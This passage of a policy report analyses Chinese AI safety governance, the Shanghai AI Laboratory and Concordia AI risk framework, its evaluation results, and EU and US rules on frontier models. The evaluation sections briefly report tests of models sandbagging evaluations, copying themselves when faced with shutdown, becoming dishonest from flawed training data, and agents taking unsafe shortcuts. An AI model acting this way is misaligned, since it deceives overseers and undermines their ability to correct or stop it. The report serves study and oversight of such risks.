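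In July 2026 a research centre under China's industry ministry began work on a safety benchmark for generative AI. Chen reported that the centre was still recruiting companies and experts to help. The benchmark would use automated stress tests and human reviewers to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It would cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard, so the centre may have adopted that standard's list. If it did, even a demanding version of the benchmark would have the same gaps as the standard.

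CAICT's voluntary evaluations, scheduled for June and July 2026, were to include automated tests of agents and an assessment of how much code AI writes on its own, according to ChinAI. These tests could reveal dangerous hacking ability, depending on what CAICT asks the models to do. Earlier CAICT work found that a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to induce it. But a certificate would provide little evidence about catastrophic risk unless CAICT said which dangerous abilities it had tested.

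Draft export controls on AI hacking tools, dated October 2026, were not yet binding but could affect releases more directly. Version 1.0 of the framework had already said that companies providing models abroad should comply with export controls. Such controls could cover weights that a developer never offers as a service in China, which the filing rules do not cover. Their effect would depend heavily on whether a general-purpose model that is good at hacking counted as a hacking tool. A narrow definition might include a specialised attack program but exclude a far more capable chatbot.

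### Whether the framework leads to binding rules or replaces them

Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would. They had some evidence for this. TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement version 1.0 only four months after its release, and standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect later that year. The call for a grading standard followed version 2.0 even more quickly. If they are right, a warning in the framework gives companies early notice of what regulators will demand.

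Political support for tighter rules has grown since then. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control". The following month, a senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. These statements make a law more likely, but neither commits the government to testing models for dangerous capabilities.

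The other reading is that guidance lets the government acknowledge catastrophic risks without imposing costly duties on its AI companies. Sheehan and Singer themselves write that Chinese policymakers hope standards and evaluations will provide guardrails without burdensome new regulations, and that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar quoted by ChinAI, says frontier AI regulation in China does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

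The response to TC260's earlier warnings supports this second reading. In 2024 it called for registering systems above a computing threshold, but the filing rules still depend on whether a service reaches the Chinese public. Version 2.0 warned about weapons in September 2025, but the national standard that took effect two months later contained no test for weapons knowledge. By contrast, labelling became binding quickly, perhaps because it fitted the government's long-standing concern with online content and did not require anyone to withhold a model.

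Both readings are probably right about different risks. The framework has been a fairly good guide to later rules on content, and the May guidelines suggest it may be one for agents too. For weapons and hacking, it has so far taken the place of binding rules. The export controls could change that for hacking if the government adopts them and applies them to model weights.

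## The risk framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

TC260 has described catastrophic risks at length without saying how dangerous a model must be before its developer should hold it back. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed nonprofit, and Concordia AI address that question in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. According to Elmgren and colleagues, the two organisations released it in July 2025, at the same time as the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Like the frameworks of leading Western developers, it has thresholds, tests and consequences. Unlike OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself, it is meant for other organisations to use. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an exemplar for developers of general-purpose models to adopt.

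The framework's central idea, a warning line that comes before a danger line, appeared in *Towards AI-45° Law* (December 2024). The "law" is the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The paper presented the warning line as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's, so although the framework's authors are Chinese, it partly draws on Western practice.

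Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July 2026. In November, staff of Concordia AI and Z.ai (Zhipu) published a companion for open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory has also tested models against the framework and published the results in separate technical reports, the first in July 2025 and version 1.5 in February 2026.

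### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

A red line marks an outcome that the authors consider unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to a red line. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Zhang and colleagues quote a biological red line from the 2025 version, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

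A developer first works out where harm could come from. AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists four sources: misuse by malicious outsiders, loss of control over the model, accidents caused by human error or a model's misjudgement, and wider harm when institutions can't keep up with the technology.

The developer then analyses each threat. Tse and colleagues use four dimensions for this:

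- The deployment environment is where the model runs and what oversight it has there.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless employee or the model itself.
- The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. Developers should pay most attention to bottleneck abilities, whose absence would most directly prevent it.
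- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. For example, a model that helps design a pathogen is less dangerous where DNA suppliers must screen their orders.

Tse and colleagues recommend weighing all four together instead of setting a pass mark for each. A model crosses a threshold when the first three add up to more risk than society can absorb, so the same model can be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another. This standard is hard to apply to open weights because it depends on "the receiving society", and a developer that publishes weights in Beijing cannot restrict them to countries with good cyber defences. A cautious developer would have to judge the risk for the least prepared society that someone could use the model to attack.

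The result places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Any model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | deploy with standard measures | publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems afterwards |
| Yellow | add safeguards and obtain authorisation | restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first or offering only an API while deciding about the weights |
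| Red | restrict development and deployment | suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. There, Version 2.0 relies on checking customers' identities, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where the model runs. A developer loses all three once it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want a lower threshold for open-weight models, so that an ability acceptable behind an API can be too dangerous to publish. An open-weight model belongs in the green zone only if the risk would stay acceptable after someone removed its refusals or retrained it to do harm. Neither the AIIA commitments nor the filing standard calls for developers to consider modified copies.

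### From a hacking test to a release decision

The laboratory tests models' hacking ability in two ways. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text, which shows how much it could help a human attacker with individual steps. In the autonomous tests, the model must find a vulnerability and turn it into a working attack by itself.

Suppose a developer tests its model in 32 simulated environments before release, with the yellow line set at eight successful attacks and the red line at 20. The model refuses many of the tasks and succeeds in only five environments, which would put it in the green zone. The testers then retrain a copy to stop refusing, and it succeeds in 14.

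A company that keeps the model on its own servers could argue that its filters and monitoring make up for the difference. A company that wants to publish the weights has to use the figure of 14, which puts its model in the yellow zone. It could let vetted security firms use the model first, or offer it only through an API. It could also train a new version without the most dangerous data, and publish that version if a modified copy succeeded in fewer than eight environments. If the first modified copy had succeeded in 22 environments, the company would have to suspend the release.

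In practice, the decision would require more judgment, because the framework defines its red lines as outcomes, and a developer has to decide which test results correspond to them.

Tse and colleagues also let developers consider what is already available. A model that can do only what cheap existing tools can do adds little risk. Models more capable than the best closed models need the most intensive testing and an outside audit. Models at the same level need standardised tests, and those well below it need only simplified evaluation and self-governance.

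This could greatly reduce what the framework demands of Chinese developers, since their models trail by about half a year in hacking. But the best closed model is a poor point of comparison if its owner filters requests and bans attackers. The comparison should be with the help a criminal could already get, which may not have included an unfiltered model that good. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that small increases in risk add up across releases. If each of five successive models is 10 percent riskier than the one before, the fifth is 61 percent riskier than the model that preceded the first.

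### The first evaluations, July 2025

The laboratory's first technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. According to the newsletter Import AI, the report covered about 20 models, including some from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

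The laboratory placed every model in the green or yellow zone in each area. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were good at changing people's opinions.

The hacking results fit the green rating. Of the 11 scenarios in the autonomous tests, nine used known software vulnerabilities and two involved getting past firewalls. According to Import AI, the more capable models handled simple attacks well but struggled with attacks that needed more reasoning or interaction. No model completed an attack from start to finish.

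The biology results were more worrying. The leading models beat human experts at spotting errors in laboratory protocols and were close to expert level at working out why a procedure had failed. Such help could plausibly lower the barriers to making a biological agent, yet the laboratory did not judge any model to have crossed a red line. That judgment is defensible because correcting a written protocol is much easier than carrying it out. But if beating experts on such a test is not enough, a developer could argue that almost any test score falls short of the red line.

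The ratings are also out of date. Concordia AI's risk-monitoring platform tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, according to its post *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A green rating for hacking in July 2025 is therefore no reason to assume that models Chinese companies released a year later would also be rated green.

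### Version 1.5 and its mitigations

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 models that were available by the end of January 2026. Eight are Chinese, with two each from Alibaba and ByteDance and one each from Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Tencent. The five Western models are OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3, and xAI's Grok-4. Of the seven main Chinese developers, only DeepSeek is missing, and the four that the AI Safety Index leaves out are all included.

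The researchers expanded the autonomous hacking tests to 32 environments, 17 of them new. They also tried out ways to reduce the risks they found, with uneven results.

| Area | Finding | Mitigation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | in capture-the-flag tests, models solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering | attacking and defending models play repeated rounds to find and fix flaws | more successful repairs |
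| Persuasion | recent reasoning models were much more capable than earlier ones | train models to resist persuasion | shifts in opinion fell by up to 62.36 percent, with no loss of general ability |
| Deception | flawed data making up 1 to 5 percent of the training examples was enough to cause dishonesty in unrelated areas | reduce the share of flawed data | small but measurable gains in honesty |
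| Agents that change as they work | agents took unsafe shortcuts and reused unsafe tools | remind agents about safety and restrict them through their instructions | only superficial protection |

The summary by Liu and colleagues groups findings by type of risk and does not sort the 13 models into zones. In the capture-the-flag tests, models tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes. This limited their usefulness to attackers, but the limit could easily disappear, since developers of coding agents are working to improve error correction.

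The researchers also tested whether models would deliberately do worse in evaluations, and whether they would copy themselves to other machines when faced with shutdown. They did not update the biological and chemical tests, so Version 1.5 adds no evidence on whether newer Chinese models could help with a biological weapon, although the first report had given good reason to check.

The mitigations do little about misuse of open weights. Repairing flaws usefully protects software that an attacker might target, but the attacker's model stays just as capable. Similarly, the persuasion training makes a model harder to persuade, which could protect an AI agent from a manipulative one, but it does not stop a model from manipulating people. The 62.36 percent figure is the best result, not the average.

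The deception result is especially relevant to open weights. One percent of a 10,000-example training set is only 100 examples, and a business adapting a downloaded model to its own work could include that many flawed ones by accident without the original developer knowing.

Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences for open-weight models. In the studies they cite, models trained this way were much harder to retrain for harmful purposes and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give such a model the missing information. Removing knowledge after training has worked less well. Researchers have broken leading methods by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

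### Comparison with OpenAI's thresholds

The two levels in OpenAI's April 2025 framework don't exactly match the yellow and red lines. A model that made existing routes to severe harm easier was only "High" under that framework, so OpenAI could still release it with stronger safeguards. "Lowering barriers" to biological agents means much the same thing, but Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI treat it as a red line, which can lead to restrictions on release or further development. Read literally, their framework is stricter than OpenAI's, but the 2025 biology results suggest that the laboratory does not interpret it that way.

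OpenAI also quantified severe harm in casualties and dollars, while the Chinese framework's biological red line has no figures. The Chinese framework is broader in one respect, because it includes a separate red line for large-scale manipulation. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for example, defines catastrophic outcomes only for cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control.

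A good framework should also say how well the safeguards have to work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers state the greatest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity, and pair each danger indicator with a target for the safeguards. A developer might decide that once its model can plan an attack on a power grid, its filters must stop 999 of every 1,000 requests for such a plan. For open weights, the target would be how much retraining a safeguard has to survive. Tse and colleagues make durability central to the yellow zone but don't set such a target, and they admit that current tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

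They also leave loss of control out of their analysis of open-weight risks, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This is debatable, since nobody can shut down every downloaded copy. They keep the red line for loss of control, so a developer would still have to suspend releasing a model that crossed it.

On paper, China already has a standard about as strict as OpenAI's. The companion document also covers open weights in more detail than a framework written mainly for closed models needs to.

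### Whether any developer has adopted it

No commercial developer appears to have committed to the framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no framework of their own when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July 2026. A Tsinghua University web page about the first technical report, which it credits to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), describes the work as "adopted by international AI safety institutions". The page does not name the institutions or mention any developer.

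Zhipu has come closest, since three of its employees wrote the open-weight companion with five people from Concordia AI. The companion covers when a developer should withhold its weights, but it only makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Zhipu to following them.

Tse and colleagues cite Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of the staged approach. The company gave access first to vetted security partners, then to more users, and published the weights last. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights. Concordia AI has worked with Zhipu, however, so it is not a neutral judge of the company. The release was in August, three months before the companion appeared, so it shows that a Chinese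 company can release a model in stages, but not that Zhipu was following the framework or will do the same again.

### Expertise without an obligation

Chinese developers can no longer say they lack the means to test for catastrophic risks. The laboratory alone tested models from ten developers for version 1.5, whereas each company would have to test only its own. AI45Lab has also put DeepSafe, a testing toolkit with more than 25 datasets, on GitHub. A company would still need to hire specialists and set its own pass marks.

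Even if the laboratory and Concordia AI keep testing companies' models, the companies still have reason to adopt the framework. Only a developer, or someone it gives early access, can run tests that could still change the decision to release a model. Liu and colleagues, like CAICT, tested models that were already available, and Tse and colleagues accept that after a red result for published weights, only the wider ecosystem can respond. Independent tests are still useful because they are harder to dismiss than a company's own and let outsiders compare developers that publish almost nothing.

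Under HSE's method, a document by respected experts becomes relevant good practice only when the regulator recognises it. State backing does not give the laboratory the power to grant that recognition. The CAC could recognise the framework, or TC260 could turn parts of it into a standard, but until one of them does, a Chinese company that ignores the framework does not break any rule or promise.

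Outsiders can still use the framework to judge a release by asking a Chinese developer which zone its model is in, whether it tested a modified copy, and who would have stopped the release if the result had been red. Zhipu would find these questions hardest to dismiss because its staff helped write the companion. It could bind itself to the framework by publishing its answers before it releases the weights of its next model.

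## European law and international agreements as a common standard

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI can only recommend that companies test for catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act makes such testing a legal duty for any company that offers a powerful enough model in Europe, wherever the company is based. This includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the Act is an obvious candidate for a common standard for all developers, although China had no part in writing it.

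### What the AI Act requires

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" has four further duties. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. Systemic risk means harm from the most capable models that could spread widely and damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it includes catastrophic risk but is broader.

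The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model is not dangerous enough to qualify. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable. It presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

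Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer places a model on the European market by selling access through an API or by uploading the weights to a public site. A Chinese lab that publishes its weights on Hugging Face is therefore covered unless it clearly excludes Europe. Tencent's licences for several Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. If a European company still builds such a model into a product, it takes on the provider's duties. The exclusion helps Tencent legally, but it doesn't stop criminals in Europe from downloading the weights.

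### The Code of Practice

The Act does not explain how to evaluate a model or how much risk is too much. To fill in these details, independent experts drafted a Code of Practice for the Commission, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

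A signatory first writes a safety and security framework. The signatory must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it sets measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It then tests the model, using enough effort and supporting software to get as much out of it as a realistic attacker could, and checks whether the model might be hiding its abilities.

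The company may go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and test again, or withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The company sends a report explaining its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, usually by the time of release. It must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights, within five.

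The Code is unusually complete among the standards that could apply to Chinese developers. The AIIA commitments don't include a promise to stop, the Chinese filing tests don't cover weapons or hacking, and the Shanghai framework is not binding. The Code resembles the frameworks of the leading Western developers, but the legal duty behind it still applies when a competitor becomes less careful.

Each company still chooses its own tiers, as under the Seoul commitments. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, but unlike the CAC, which in effect approves chatbots in advance, it does not approve models before release. The public may see little, because a company must publish summaries of its framework and reports only when they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

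### Open-weight models under European law

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The developer of an open model that poses systemic risk must test it as thoroughly as a developer that keeps its model's weights private.

The Code also requires safeguards that withstand attempts to retrain or trick the model, given how the company plans to release it. For downloadable weights, filters and ordinary refusal training would not meet this requirement. If tests show that a retrained copy could help with a biological weapon, the developer has to reduce that ability or not publish the weights.

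The rules on theft are more lenient. A signatory has to protect a model's weights only until it publishes them, and not at all if a more capable model is already available for download. Most Chinese open-weight models are less capable than the best open one, so their developers could often use this exemption. The exemption is reasonable because a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one he can get for free.

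The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider can comply by closing its API or asking Hugging Face to remove the weights, but copies that people have already downloaded would remain.

### Signatures and enforcement

No Chinese company was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in August 2025, and none appears to have joined since. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so Chinese companies are not the only ones outside the code. Without a signature, an evaluator can't accuse a company of breaking a promise, as it could with the AIIA commitments.

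The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for companies whose turnover exceeds €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore owe up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover, while a group with a turnover of €100 billion could owe up to €3 billion, or 3 percent.

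The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers by early December 2026. This is little evidence of weak resolve, because the Commission took two years to fine the social network X €120 million after opening a case under another digital law. A more lasting difficulty is that a Chinese lab may have no office, staff or money in Europe. Alibaba has a European cloud business to lose, but a lab that earns nothing there could ignore a fine, and the Commission would have to put pressure on the sites and cloud companies that host its models.

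### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws on similar subjects. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to make it similar to the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | more than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
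| Annual revenue | no minimum | above $500 million for the main duties | above $500 million |
| Reports of serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or a model beyond human control. It leaves the thresholds and tests to the developer. But a developer that violates its own published framework can be fined, so the law makes a company's commitments binding,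 which the AIIA has never done.

The revenue test excludes most of the Chinese start-ups, at least for now. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was about 312 million yuan, or $43 million, according to its share prospectus. It would have to grow more than elevenfold to reach $500 million, which AI companies can do within a few years. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent passed $500 million long ago, so the main duties would apply to them if they also met the compute threshold and did enough business in the state for its law to reach them. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A company that sells API access to New Yorkers would find it hard to argue that the law doesn't cover it, while one that only uploads its weights from Hangzhou would have a better case.

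### Whether Chinese models cross the compute lines

Outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. The factor of six is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

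The calculation counts only active parameters, because many large models use a small share of their parameters for each token. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives the model's total size as 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active, and its training data as 15.5 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion operations, or 3 × 10^24, which is under a third of the European threshold and about 3 percent of the Californian one. Using the total number of parameters would give nearly 10^26 and wrongly place Kimi K2 far above the European threshold.

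Two developers have published the necessary figures for models from 2026.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the European line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30 percent |
| Zhipu's GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68 percent |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | at least 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 94 percent |

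These estimates cover only the main phase of training. The Commission also counts later training, such as practice on coding tasks, and computing used to generate artificial training data. Kimi K2 would have reached the European threshold only if this additional computing was more than twice that of the main phase, which is unlikely. DeepSeek V4-Pro needed only 6 percent more, so it probably crossed the threshold. None of the three models is close to 10^26.

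It is harder to tell which thresholds Alibaba's largest models reach. The company has said that Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, has more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but not how many parameters are active. The model would reach the European threshold with 46 billion active parameters, which is plausible for its size, but it would need an implausible 463 billion to reach the Californian one.

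On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. If Anthropic can lead the field below that threshold, a Chinese company can stay a few months behind without coming close to it. The threshold is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model is dangerous, and a Chinese developer could truthfully report that it is exempt while publishing the weights of a model that could break into a hospital's network.

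The European threshold is lower, and it depends less on compute because the Commission can designate models. But designation takes time. If a developer publishes a model's weights twelve days after launch, as Moonshot planned with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Commission would have to assess the model very quickly for a designation to affect the release.

### Standards written by international experts

China took part in the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. It nominated a member of the advisory panel, alongside more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States. Two Tsinghua University professors were senior advisers, and a Concordia AI staff member helped write the report. No Chinese AI company was among the industry reviewers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic,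 Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The International AI Safety Report is a poor benchmark because it deliberately sets no standard that a developer could pass or fail. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations in it, and the panel gave technical feedback without endorsing any approach to regulation. The report is more useful as evidence of what careful companies do. In 2025, for instance, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A Chinese developer that publishes a model without similar safeguards after an equally inconclusive test is taking a risk that others in the field chose to reduce, and it can't dismiss the report as purely Western.

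ISO/IEC 42001 has more formal authority. A committee that includes China developed it, the world's two main standards bodies published it in December 2023, and China has since adopted it as a recommended national standard. It describes a management system for AI, in which a company assigns responsibilities, sets a policy, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, chooses controls, checks whether they work and corrects those that don't. An outside auditor can then certify the management system. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

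Under the standard, the developer decides which risks to accept and which of its activities the certificate covers. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing risks and follows it, even if the procedure doesn't cover pathogens. Certification can show that a developer is organised enough to keep its promises, but the standard doesn't set the level of safety those promises must meet.

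Among experts, the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers, have come closest to setting limits. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or seek undue power. None should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its makers about its ability to do any of these things.

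Most of these limits concern what a system can do rather than how people usually use it, so they suit open-weight models. They were also written jointly, so neither side can call them foreign. But "substantially" has no numerical threshold. A strict reader could say that some American models have already crossed the red line on cyberattacks, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. An evaluator can use the red lines to identify which dangers a developer should have tested for, but not which results should have stopped the release. The signatories spoke only for themselves, so the red lines don't bind any company or government.

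### The China-led organisation and the talks with Washington

China prefers global rules made by a body in which all countries take part. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for risk assessment, testing systems and sharing information about threats. The organisation existed by September 2026. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that when a foreign reporter mentioned its recent founding in a question, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

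The organisation could eventually write tests that Chinese companies would find hard to refuse, and it would give developing countries more say than they had in Brussels. It does not appear to have issued a capability threshold or a required test so far. The action plan contains neither, and nobody could use its call for a testing system to decide whether a particular model was safe to publish.

The reporter also suggested to Guo that China's new arrangement with the United States followed the narrower American approach, with its focus on safety and warnings. That arrangement began in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing and the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI guardrails (Yaqiu Wang, *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, 2026). In September they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater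 Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it a dialogue on AI. Both said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

An incident channel could limit the damage from an agent that escapes control. This was one of the main risks the American side hoped to reach a consensus on, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). But the governments have not made clear how serious an incident must be before one has to warn the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that their public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

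On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American and Chinese testers used the same biological or hacking tests, evaluators could compare a Kimi model with a Claude model directly. They would still need to agree on what score indicated too much danger, and exchanging methods wouldn't oblige any company to use them.

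Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology. Because neither leader has defined the guardrails, they can't be used to judge a refusal rate or a decision to publish weights.

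Trump and Xi's clearest agreement was that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent described this as one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers only military use, so it doesn't help decide what Moonshot or DeepSeek should do before a release. In the same interview, Bessent called for American labs to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Officials who see the other side's models as a threat may be reluctant to share their best tests.

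In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the Chinese and American governments next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. He considers the incident channel a good first step, but one that only works after a problem has occurred. He thinks the obstacle is not only in Beijing, because an idea that has already become American policy also stands in the way.

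### Whether Europe's rules can be the common standard

European law is currently the closest thing to a common standard. It imposes binding duties, names catastrophic risks, requires testing before release, gives a regulator the power to act, and treats companies from every country alike. Each of the international agreements lacks at least two of these features.

The main objection to the European standard is that China had no part in writing it. European institutions passed the Act, and the Code's drafters worked for the Commission. Beijing is sensitive to this kind of exclusion. When a reporter asked in November 2026 about a declaration on AI by the United States and nine other countries, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles (Yicai, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理*, 2026). Mao was not talking about European law, but a Chinese developer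 could make the same complaint about it.

The complaint that China did not help write Europe's rules is weak for models offered in Europe. China's own Interim Measures apply to foreign services that reach the Chinese public, and the Cyberspace Administration of China can have those services blocked, although no American or European helped write the measures. A government that regulates foreign chatbots in its own market can hardly object when Europe does the same. Chinese companies can also choose not to offer their models in Europe, as Tencent did.

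The complaint is stronger if an evaluator wants to apply the European rules to a model offered only in China or Brazil. Europe has no authority over such a model, so the case for applying the rules would have to rest on their content. The Chinese developers' position is weaker on content, because the four risks in the Code are almost the same as those covered by the red lines of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Both documents also call for testing before release and for withholding a model whose risk is too high. Bengio, who helped draft the Code's safety chapter, agreed on the Beijing red lines with Chinese scientists a year earlier.

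This similarity may not extend to the Chinese government. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against the growing belief among Western researchers and developers that Chinese views of AI safety are converging with their own. The filing tests, in which officials focus mostly on content, support that warning. Agreement between a state-backed laboratory and the Commission's experts shows that Chinese specialists find the approach reasonable, but not that the CAC would adopt it.

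China's absence also matters for the technical details. The Code relies on state-of-the-art testing, and specialists outside China have largely decided what counts as state of the art. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes how China was left out of the international network of national AI safety institutes, some of whose members tested models together. If the AI Office judged a Chinese model with methods that no Chinese institute had helped develop, the developer could reasonably ask whether the tests worked as well in Chinese as in English and whether they had been tried on models built like its own.

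The AI Office could answer this objection without changing the law by inviting Chinese institutes to check its tests and accepting evaluations from qualified Chinese testers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, already tests both Chinese and Western models. A Chinese developer could then meet the European duties with tests run in Shanghai, as long as the testers were independent of the developer and finished before it published the weights.

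## Zhipu and the release of GLM-5.2

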